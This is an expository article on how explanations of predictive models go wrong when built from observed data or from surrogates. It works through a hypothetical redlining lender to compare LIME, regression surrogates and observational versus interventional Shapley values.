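# The dangers of explaining a model through observed data or through a surrogate fitted to mimic it

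## Models, surrogates and what makes an explanation faithful

A predictive model is a function that takes features, the inputs that describe a case, and returns an output such as a score, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. A bank's credit model might take an applicant's income, debts and zip code and return the probability that the applicant will default. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts act on outputs like these, and the people affected often want to know why the model returned the output it did.

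Many models cannot be explained just by reading them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private.

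People who have to explain such a model often take one of two shortcuts. They may look for patterns in the cases the model has already handled and the outputs it gave. If applicants with low incomes mostly get refusals, for example, income looks like the reason. Or they may fit a simple model to those outputs and explain the simple model instead. Fiddler Labs' *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World*, a blog post from a company that sells software for monitoring models, describes both shortcuts as tempting and warns that they can be dangerous. When a feature the model ignores is correlated with one it uses, the explanation may credit the ignored feature.

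### Global and local surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model that someone fits to reproduce another model's outputs and then interprets in its place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as typical forms. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the features, and a rule list is a series of if-then statements. A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by weights and adds up the results. Fitting a surrogate works like ordinary machine learning, except that the surrogate learns from the opaque model's outputs rather than from what actually happened to the borrowers or patients.

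Global surrogates approximate a model across its whole range of inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented an early example in the mid-1990s. Its algorithm, TREPAN, grew a decision tree to mimic a trained neural network's classifications. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test cases. TREPAN learned both from recorded cases and from new ones, which it generated by drawing each feature's value from that feature's own distribution and then had the network classify. These generated cases need not keep the correlations of the original data, so they provide information about the network that the records may lack.

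Local surrogates describe a model's behaviour only near one case. The best-known method is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for classifiers of any kind. LIME makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, copies with some of the words deleted) and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of terms to the results, minimising the squared difference between formula and model and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The terms in the formula are the explanation. The formula may not hold elsewhere, since a feature can matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all across the population.

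Such explanations can be very useful because they can reveal problems that a model's accuracy alone does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

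Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no outputs it is usually the share of cases on which the two agree, which is how Craven and Shavlik arrived at their percentages. For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared gap between them:

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, and E is the average over inputs X drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. A smaller D means higher fidelity. Computing D only requires running both models.

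A surrogate's measured fidelity depends a good deal on the distribution of inputs used to test it. Burger picked 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary, scattered random inputs around each and fitted a surrogate to each set. The average squared gap between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the full sets but 0.109 close to the original points, which the surrogates were meant to explain. A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the inputs used to compute it are also reported.

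A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still be inaccurate about the world, because it also reproduces the model's errors. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked a network's outputs but predicted the real quantity less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on, and how. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness more broadly, as accurately representing the reasoning process behind a prediction. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers use "faithful" loosely. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, call a formula "locally faithful" when its outputs match the model's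 near one case, which is fidelity rather than faithfulness.

An example from Rudin shows how a surrogate can have high fidelity and still misdescribe the model. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. In the data she has worked with, though, race correlates with both. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the model's outputs fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is Black, but that rule would be a false account of what the model computes. Rudin prefers to call the products of such methods "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and that term suits this kind of case.

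Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, mostly without stating it. The assumption fails for language models as well as for simple rules. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models and found that those giving the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt drive it.

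If a surrogate agreed with the model on every possible input, the two would be the same function, and their outputs would depend on the same features. Real surrogates are simpler than the models they copy and do not match them on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary across models and across regions of the inputs.

### Dependence, correlation and cause

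Much of the confusion about explanations comes from treating three questions as one: what the model's output depends on, what it correlates with, and what causes the outcome in the world.

A model's output depends on a feature if changing that feature, with the others held fixed, changes the output for at least some inputs. This is a property of the function alone, whereas the correlation between a feature and the output also varies with the population. The same credit model can produce scores that track income closely in one city and barely at all in another. The causes of default, such as a lost job or a hospital bill, would be the same if the lender had never built a model. Fiddler Labs gives the example of zip code, which may change a model's prediction without causing the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

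In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) use two simulations to show that a model can depend on features that do not affect the target. In the first, they trained a model on 20 features of random noise to predict a target that was also noise. The model overfitted, and its outputs depended on features unrelated to the target. In the second, they generated data from a known set of causal relations and fitted a linear model with five features. All five weights were about a third in magnitude and the model explained 94 per cent of the variance, yet three of the five features did not cause the target. A model trained to predict will use whatever correlates with the target, including the target's effects, just as a fever helps to predict an infection without causing it.

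Specialists sometimes describe an explanation as "true to the model" or "true to the data". According to Molnar and colleagues, the first kind shows the model's mechanism, and the second shows associations among the features and the target. Someone studying a disease may well prefer the associations, but they mislead a reader who takes them for the model's mechanism.

### Observation and intervention

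Observational data consist of inputs as they occur in the world, with their correlations intact, along with the model's outputs on them. Intervening means changing one input while holding the others fixed and recording the model's new output.

Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and its risk model uses only the Celsius column. In the records the two columns always move together, so no quantity of past cases can show which one matters. Two edits can. Raising the Celsius value alone changes the risk score, and raising the Fahrenheit value alone does not. (One edit without effect shows only that the feature made no difference to that patient, so a careful tester repeats it on many.)

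A drawback of the method is that the edited record describes a patient who cannot exist. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning that its combination of feature values rarely or never occurs in the data. Molnar and colleagues warn that the model had little or no training data near such inputs and that its outputs for them can mislead. How much this should count against interventions is disputed, and depends largely on whether the aim is to learn about the model or about the people in the data.

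Intervening on a model is at least quick and easy. Anyone who can query it can run it on any input, as often as they like. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model investigated medical risk models through queries alone, and the median run took 16 minutes.

Experimenting on people is much harder. To find out whether a loss of income causes default, a researcher would have to change incomes at random and wait, as in a randomised controlled trial. Many such trials are impractical or unethical. The Fiddler Labs post gives the example of asking someone to take up smoking, and concludes, "We can probe models as we wish, but not people." Epidemiologists and economists often have to rely on observational data, but a bank explaining its own model can experiment on it directly. A rejected applicant or a journalist without access to the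 model must also rely on observational data.

### Redlining and zip code as a proxy

The standard illustration of these problems comes from lending and draws on the history of redlining. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines it as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. Insurers have done the same, and redlining can also mean charging people higher prices.

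The familiar redlining maps date from the 1930s. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Mapping Inequality*, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency set up to help struggling mortgage borrowers, recruited local lenders and appraisers to grade neighbourhoods by credit risk in nearly 250 cities. Red was the lowest grade, and predominantly Black neighbourhoods generally received it.

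It is less clear how much effect the maps themselves had. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) concludes that they very probably did not guide federal lending, since the HOLC had made 90 per cent of its loans before the mapping began. It assigns more of the blame to the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934 and had its own maps, which have since been destroyed. In Baltimore, the researchers found only 25 Black households with loans insured by that agency between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers. The agency's 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". According to Federal Reserve History, it also recommended covenants that restricted who could live in a property based on race.

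The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racially motivated redlining. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and national origin, among other grounds (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 affirmed that banks must serve the poorer communities where they operate. Federal enforcement has since narrowed. Under a rule that took effect in July 2026, the 1974 act does not cover practices that are discriminatory only in their effects (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). Two organisations sued in October to challenge the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

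A proxy is a feature that carries information about another attribute because the two are correlated. Zip code is a proxy for race in the United States because covenants and lending rules like these helped sort people into neighbourhoods by race. The correlation is probably weaker than it was, because the FRED Blog reports that the Black population spread more evenly across the old HOLC grades in the 30 years after the new laws. But it has not disappeared, so a model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat applicants differently by race if it uses their zip codes. Zip code also correlates with income, so someone explaining the model from its outputs can use income in place of zip code.

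### Two ways to be wrong

Fiddler Labs writes that an explanation should ideally identify "all and only" the factors causally responsible for a prediction. An explanation can fail this standard by missing a feature the model uses or by naming one it does not use. Many explanations also give each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the output, and these numbers can be wrong even when the list of features is right.

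An explanation can hide a forbidden or suspect input from a regulator by omitting a feature the model uses. It can also cite a feature the model doesn't use, which can lead an applicant to improve something that will never change the score. If a lender's model uses only zip code and the explanation cites only income, the explanation makes both errors.

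## The redlining lender, worked through with numbers

The lender example comes from Dan Frankowski and Ankur Taly's July 2019 post on causality for the Fiddler blog. In the example, a credit model receives each applicant's income and zip code but relies only on the zip code. The post contains no figures, so the numbers here are hypothetical.

A lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them in zip A and half in zip B. Its model denies everyone in B and nobody in A. Most people in B have low incomes and most people in A have high ones.

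| | Low income | High income | Total | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip A | 50 | 450 | 500 | Approves all |
| Zip B | 450 | 50 | 500 | Denies all |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | |
| Denial rate | 90% | 10% | 50% | |

An analyst who looks only at incomes and decisions will see a denial rate of 90 per cent for low earners and 10 per cent for high earners. The obvious surrogate is to deny anyone with a low income. This rule matches the model on the 450 low earners in B and the 450 high earners in A, so its fidelity is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. Craven and Shavlik's trees had similar scores on real neural networks, so the figure would probably not worry anyone.

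### The hundred errors

The income rule is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 applicants. It approves the 50 high earners in B, whom the model denies, and denies the 50 low earners in A, whom the model approves. For the other 900, an income rule and a zip code rule give the same answer, so an analyst who dismisses the 10 per cent error as noise discards the only records that can show which rule the lender uses.

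Breaking fidelity down by group may not help. The income rule's fidelity is 90 per cent among low earners, among high earners, in A and in B. Only a breakdown by both features at once shows that fidelity is zero for high earners in B and for low earners in A.

The gaps between groups can be easier to see in real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured surrogates' fidelity separately for different groups of people. When a decision tree was the surrogate for a model of hospital data, its fidelity differed by 8.1 per cent between male and female patients, while the model's own performance differed by only 3.6 per cent. Training fairer models reduced most such gaps but did not close them. The study suggests that one cause may be that other features indirectly predict membership of a protected group.

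### Two queries

Anyone who can run the model can quickly check whether it relies on zip code or income. The model denies a low earner from B. If we change her zip code to A and leave her income alone, the model approves her. If we instead keep her in B and raise her income, the model still denies her. Fiddler Labs proposes this pair of tests and concludes from them that zip code is causal to the model's prediction and income is not.

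With two features, each with two values, there are four kinds of applicant. The original application and the two edits cover three of them, and the records show that the model approves the fourth, high earners in A, so together they determine the lender's whole rule.

Other models would need more queries. Suppose a second lender denied anyone who lived in B or had a low income. A low earner in B would still be denied if the tester changed only her zip code or only her income, so a tester who stopped there might think that neither feature mattered. Repeating the test on a high earner from B would reveal the effect of zip code, because that applicant would be approved if moved to A.

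The two edited applications describe a low earner in A and a high earner in B, the same kinds of applicants on which the surrogate made its 100 errors. The records contain few such applicants, but a tester can create as many of these applications as needed, and could do so even if the records contained none.

### What a wrong reason costs an applicant

Suppose the lender tells the applicant from B that her income was too low. Judging by the denial rates, a higher income would cut her risk of denial from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. She might take a second job for a year to raise her income. If she then reapplied from the same address, the model would deny her again, just as it denied all 50 high earners in B.

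The extra income does nothing for this application, and she has gone a year without the loan. If she had known the real reason, she could have complained about redlining or gone straight to a lender that ignores zip codes. She has little cause to do either when the stated reason is income, because lenders commonly consider it and it sounds like a fair basis for a refusal.

### Adding race, which the model never receives

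Now suppose that 400 of the 500 applicants in B belong to a racial minority, as do 100 of the 500 in A. The model does not receive race as an input, but it denies 80 per cent of minority applicants and 20 per cent of the others.

A surrogate that denies every minority applicant would agree with the model on 400 people in B and 400 in A, a fidelity of 80 per cent. The same data therefore also support an explanation based on race. That explanation is false as a description of the model's inputs, because the model has no race field to change.

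The racial disparity in outcomes is still real. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) uses redlining to illustrate the difference between direct and indirect influence. A common test of direct influence replaces a feature with random noise and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Replacing race with noise would not lower accuracy here, because the lender's model does not use race, yet race influences the outcome indirectly through zip code. Removing race and zip code together would reveal their combined influence, but it would also remove anything useful that zip code indicates apart from race. An explanation should distinguish the true claim that the model denies minority applicants four times as often from the false claim that it uses race.

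A model can use zip code without producing such a disparity. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a hypothetical bank that serves two predominantly white zip codes and two predominantly Black ones. If the bank's rule singles out one of each, race does not predict how the rule classifies an applicant, so the rule is not a proxy for race under the paper's definition. Zip code still influences that model's decisions, but whether it acts as a proxy depends on which codes the model groups together and who lives in them.

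Postal codes can be a very close proxy for race. *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020) replaced the postal area feature in a Brazilian credit model with the racial composition of the applicant's neighbourhood. The new model's error rates were virtually identical to the original's at every threshold. The new model was also easier to interpret, because it showed that the feature raised the predicted risk of default more as the share of non-white people living around an applicant increased.

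Explaining the lender's decisions by income can also make the disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose that within each zip code, minority applicants and others have the same mix of incomes. The income rule would then deny 74 per cent of minority applicants and 26 per cent of the rest, a gap of 48 percentage points, compared with 60 for the model. The gap shrinks mainly because the surrogate approves 40 high-earning minority applicants in B and denies 40 low-earning non-minority applicants in A. *Fairwashing* (2019) measures unfairness by this kind of gap, and uses the term "fairwashing" for cases where a surrogate has high fidelity but is significantly less unfair than the model it explains.

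### When a surrogate finds the rule

A surrogate could get this lender right, because the records contain the information it needs. An analyst who tabulated the decisions by zip code and income together would see that the model denies every low earner in B and none in A.

A linear surrogate can find the same thing. Let z be 1 for applicants in B and 0 for those in A, and let m be 1 for low earners and 0 for high earners. Ordinary least squares fits the formula

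denial ≈ a + b·z + c·m

by choosing the a, b and c that minimise the average squared error. Since the model denies exactly those applicants with z = 1, the weights a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 fit perfectly. No other weights do. To fit the high earners in A, a must be 0. To fit the low earners in A, a + c must be 0, so c is 0 as well. The applicants in B then require b = 1. The surrogate returns zip code alone.

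One low earner in A or one high earner in B is enough for the argument, but the evidence is much weaker with one than with 100. Suppose the fit moves a share t of the weight from zip code to income. The formula is then off by t for every applicant who is a low earner in A or a high earner in B, and exact for the rest. With 100 such applicants the average squared error is 0.1t², and with one it is 0.001t². A few mistakes in the records could easily outweigh an error that small.

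A penalty on large weights, which analysts often add to make a fit more stable, could do the same. A ridge penalty adds λ(b² + c²) to the average squared error, where the analyst chooses λ. With the original 1,000 applicants and λ = 0.05, the best weights are 0.7 for zip code and 0.2 for income. If the analyst uses the formula to deny anyone who scores above 0.5, its decisions still match the model's on all 1,000 applicants. Despite this perfect fidelity, anyone reading the weights would think that the model used income.

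An analyst who can query the model can test it on applicants whose zip code and income are uncorrelated, unlike those in the records. Drawing the two separately, each with even odds, would give about 250 applicants with each combination per 1,000. On those inputs, the income rule agrees with the model only half the time, while the zip code rule still agrees every time.

LIME works in much this way on tabular data, because by default it draws a new value for each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that features the model does not use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Their proof covers numerical features and assumes that LIME keeps all of them rather than selecting a few. They also found that LIME can miss features the model does use. It sorts each feature's values into ranges, and if the case being explained falls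 in the middle range, the feature's weight can fall to zero. In one experiment with a linear model, switching from four ranges to five brought every weight close to zero. So LIME's sampling protects against blaming income for the lender's decisions, but an analyst who chooses poor settings can still miss a real influence.

### When it fails

The surrogate fails most plainly when it never receives zip code. An outside analyst might have records with addresses removed to protect applicants' privacy, and fit a linear surrogate to income and race. If both racial groups have the same mix of incomes within each zip code, as before, least squares gives a weight of about 0.67 to low income and 0.28 to minority status. Each feature appears to matter even after allowing for the other, but the model uses neither. Rudin makes a similar objection to a linear model of COMPAS that was fitted by the news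 organisation ProPublica and depended on race.

The analyst would at least have a warning sign in this case, because the records would contain low earners of the same race who received different decisions. If the model always treats identical applications alike, it must be using something the analyst does not have. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a statistical test for such missing features, intended for auditors who cannot query the model. The test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key feature used in COMPAS. Such a test can warn an auditor not to trust a surrogate's account, but it does not identify the missing feature.

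A surrogate can also fail when it has zip code but cannot use it well. Real lenders deal with thousands of codes, while income is a single number. Suppose the applicants are spread evenly over 1,000 zip codes and the model denies everyone in 500 of them. A decision tree that asks about one code at a time can identify ten of the denied codes with ten questions. If it approves everyone else, it agrees with the model on 51 per cent of applicants. A tree that asks one question about income still agrees on 90 per cent. An analyst who wants a small surrogate will get one that uses income, although zip code determines every decision.

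LightGBM's *Features*, part of the documentation for a program that builds decision trees, describes this problem for features with many categories. Trees that treat each category as a separate yes-or-no feature have to grow very deep to be accurate. LightGBM instead looks for the best way to divide the categories into two groups. There are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to divide k categories, too many to try when k is large, so the program sorts the categories by their results in training and looks for the best place to cut the sorted list. For this lender, one cut would separate the denied codes from the approved ones.

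The resulting rule is correct but contains a list of 500 codes, which hardly anyone will want to read. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes a method for replacing such a list with a description of the places on it. From rules that refuse free delivery to particular zip codes, and background data showing that those codes are minority neighbourhoods, the method would derive the general rule that minority neighbourhoods do not get free delivery. It would also attach bounds on the rule's statistical confidence and causal validity. A regulator can learn more from such a summary than from the list. But the summary relies on neighbourhood demographics, which the model never receives, and it would be wrong about any denied zip code where few minority residents live.

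The last kind of failure is harder to avoid. Suppose everyone in B has a low income and everyone in A has a high one. The income rule now has 100 per cent fidelity, and there is no way to tell the two features apart from the records, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns. Any weights for zip code and income that add up to 1 fit perfectly, so the explanation depends on how the fitting method chooses among them.

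A ridge penalty breaks these ties by dividing the weight equally. *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019) gives the example of a linear model with a weight of 4 on one feature, then adds an exact copy of that feature. Weights of 4 and 0, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2 all produce the same predictions. Their squares sum to 16, 10 and 8, so the ridge penalty favours the equal split. For the lender, a light penalty of λ = 0.01 gives zip code and income a weight of 0.49 each. Fiddler Labs expects a naive explanation algorithm to produce the same equal split when two features are perfectly correlated, and Shapley attributions based on the records can also divide the credit this way.

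Even the equal split depends on how the analyst codes the features. If low income were coded as 2 instead of 1, the ridge fit would give income twice the weight of zip code. A lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, is the same for every split between identical features as long as neither weight is negative. The problem also arises when the correlation is imperfect. Kempe and Rosenberg show a simulation with groups of features correlated at about 0.97, in which the lasso's division of weight within each group looks almost arbitrary.

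Chen, He and colleagues write in *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* that a decision tree needing one of two perfectly correlated features will choose at random. In a random forest, whose trees are grown independently, about half the trees would use zip code and half income, so each feature would seem less important than the information they share. Boosting grows trees one after another, each built mainly to correct the earlier ones' errors, and in theory it puts all the importance on whichever feature it chose first, which for this lender could be income.

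## Shapley values computed from observed data and from interventions

When two features are correlated, how a fitted formula or tree divides the credit between them depends on how the analyst fits it. Shapley values divide the credit by an explicit rule, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The rule is now one of the most popular ways to attribute a model's output to its features, largely through the software package SHAP. But there are two common ways to apply it to a model, and they give different answers for the redlining lender.

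### Sharing a prediction among features

In Shapley's setting, a value function v gives the amount v(S) that any group of players S would earn without the others. Imagine the players joining one at a time, with each receiving credit for the amount by which earnings rise when they join. That amount may depend on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. With n players, player i's share is

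φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With only two players, each one's share is the average of what it adds by joining first and what it adds by joining last.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to what the full team earns beyond what the empty team would (efficiency). Players who always add the same amount get the same share (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

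To explain a prediction, analysts treat the features of one case as the players and the model's output as the earnings. Earnings are hard to define for a group that leaves out some features. For example, v({income}) should be the model's output when only the applicant's income is known, but the model cannot run without a zip code. Analysts usually fill in the missing features with many different values and average the outputs, but they disagree about where those values should come from.

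### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Observational Shapley values draw the absent features from cases that share the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the known values in the case being explained. Interventional Shapley values keep the known values and draw the absent features from the whole population:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Many papers call the observational kind "conditional" or "on-manifold" and the interventional kind "marginal" or "off-manifold".

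The lender's model returns 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. For a low earner in zip B, the two value functions differ only when income is the one known feature. The observational function averages the model's output over real low earners, 90 per cent of whom live in B. The interventional function averages it after combining her low income with zip codes drawn from all applicants, half of whom live in B.

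| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(zip code) | 1 | 1 |
| v(income) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to zip code** | **0.3** | **0.5** |
| **Attribution to income** | **0.2** | **0** |

In the observational column, zip code adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins after income, which averages to 0.3. Income adds 0.4 if it joins first and nothing after zip code, which averages to 0.2. In the interventional column, income adds nothing in either order. Both pairs of attributions add up to 0.5, the difference between her output and the average, so checking the total does not show which pair is right.

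The observational explanation for a high earner in B is even stranger, assigning 0.7 to zip code and −0.2 to income. The model would have denied her at any income, but a reader could take the negative value to mean that her high income partly protected her from denial.

The observational attribution to income grows with the correlation between income and zip code. If r is the share of low earners who live in B, the attribution to income for a low earner in B is (r − 0.5)/2. This is 0 when income and zip code are unrelated and 0.25 when they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, zip code also gets 0.25, the equal split that Fiddler Labs expected from a naive algorithm. The interventional attributions are 0.5 for zip code and 0 for income at every value of r.

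### A non-zero attribution without dependence

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the problem with a model that takes two bits. The model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, returns the first bit and ignores the second. In the data, the two bits are always equal, and each is 1 half the time.

The observational value function starts at 1/2 when neither bit is known. Learning the second bit reveals the first, so v moves to x₂, which equals x₁. Once the first bit is known, learning the second changes nothing. The second bit's attribution is therefore

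φ₂ = ½ (x₁ − ½) + ½ (0) = x₁/2 − 1/4

With conditional expectations, the second bit's attribution is 1/4 when the bits are 1 and −1/4 when they are 0, so it is never zero. With the interventional function, learning the second bit leaves v at 1/2, and its attribution is always zero. Janzing and his co-authors state a general lemma that if conditional expectations fill in the absent features, φᵢ ≠ 0 does not imply that f depends on xᵢ.

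The lemma is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The guarantee applies to v, which takes a list of known features as input, while the model f takes the features' values. Learning the second bit changes v even though changing the bit never changes f, so the guarantee does not cover that bit.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already noticed this failure, and they state the missing requirement as a property of the model itself. Feature i is a dummy if

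f(xᵢ, x_rest) = f(xᵢ′, x_rest)

for any two values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every combination of the other features. Their Dummy axiom requires every such feature to get an attribution of zero. Interventional values always satisfy it. Observational values satisfy it when the features are independent, but can violate it otherwise.

One of their examples shows how large the violation can be. A model returns y² and ignores x. Nearly all the records have (x, y) equal to (1, 1) or (1, 2), and a very few have (5, 5). For one of these rare records, the output is 25, about 22.5 above average, and the observational method gives x and y 11.25 each. Either value alone identifies the record as rare, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit.

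When measurements are continuous, a patient may share no exact value with any other record, so each feature alone identifies that patient. All the features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does with them. Analysts can avoid this by averaging over patients with similar values, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be, and no setting is clearly right.

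The Dummy axiom guarantees a zero attribution for an unused feature, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, the interventional attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes how a zero can also arise when a feature raises v on joining some groups and lowers it on joining others, so that the contributions cancel. The paper does not claim that this is common.

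### Changing an input and changing a person

Janzing and colleagues also justify interventional values by deriving them from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, whose notation distinguishes observation from intervention. E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y in cases where X₁ happens to equal x₁, while E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of Y after someone sets X₁ to x₁.

Suppose a hidden common cause influences three inputs, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which together determine Y. Seeing a high X₁ is a clue that X₂ and X₃ are high too, so the observed average of Y partly reflects their influence. Setting X₁ by hand gives no such clue. Pearl's rules yield

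E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃

The formula for the observed average is the same except that it has p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) in place of p(x₂, x₃). The intervention breaks the link between X₁ and the other two inputs but leaves X₂ and X₃ correlated with each other. (Some earlier methods broke those links as well, by drawing each absent feature separately, and this can change the result.)

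Applying this to people usually requires knowing what causes what. Income affects where people can afford to live, and where they live affects what jobs they can get. Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. The real attributes may influence one another in any way at all. The entered values do not, because typing a new income into a form does not change the zip code on it. The only causal fact they need is that the inputs cause the output, and from this it follows that

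E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function.

Other researchers do want to include the effects of real attributes on one another. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes work by Heskes and colleagues that treats real features and inputs as the same thing and accounts for the causal relations among the features. Suppose low income causes people to live in B and nothing else links the two. Giving someone a low income would then put her in B 90 per cent of the time, and this approach would attribute 0.2 of the denial to income, the same as the observational method. That could be a useful estimate of how poverty leads to loan refusals, but it would still be wrong to tell her that the lender's model uses her income.

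### What SHAP defines and what it computes

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the observational value function. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, their general-purpose program, KernelSHAP, approximates them with the interventional function, which would be exact if the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue, with supporting simulations, that the interventional function is the right quantity and the original definition was wrong. They mainly wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

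The original version of TreeSHAP, the program for tree models, estimated the conditional expectations from the number of training records in each branch. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, classify this as an observational method, but note that it cannot credit a feature that the trees never use, since the trees hold no information about that feature's distribution. In one comparison by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, this method gave roughly the same results as the interventional method.

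SHAP's tree program, TreeSHAP, later moved toward the interventional values that Janzing and his co-authors recommended. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes the interventional version as the one that TreeSHAP implements. According to Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, TreeSHAP can still compute Shapley values from observed data or from interventions, and recent releases use interventions by default. An analyst who keeps that default would get zero for income in the redlining lender's model.

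### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's outputs for off-distribution inputs, which can mislead. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes this argument about related methods that shuffle one feature's values among the records and measure how the predictions change. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

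They show how such inputs distort the results for a random forest. The forest learned to predict a target that depended only on x₁, from 200 points at which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Where points were plentiful, the forest's output correctly varied with x₁ alone. Almost no points had a low x₁ and a high x₂, so each tree reused a prediction from a neighbouring region there, and some trees took it from points with a similar x₂. As a result, the forest's output in that region also varied with x₂. Shuffling creates many points in such regions, which makes x₂ look important.

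The result still describes the forest correctly, since the forest's output does change with x₂ in those regions. The complaint is that the regions contain hardly any real cases, so they have little relevance to the predictions anyone wants explained. Hooker and Mentch also found that linear models were unaffected, because they apply the same weights everywhere.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) goes further and says that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even of a linear model. But it counts the observational value as the true one. For a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so the disagreement is entirely about how to define the true attribution. The paper also extends KernelSHAP to handle dependent features, and Janzing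 and his co-authors cite this extension as an example of the improvement they consider mistaken.

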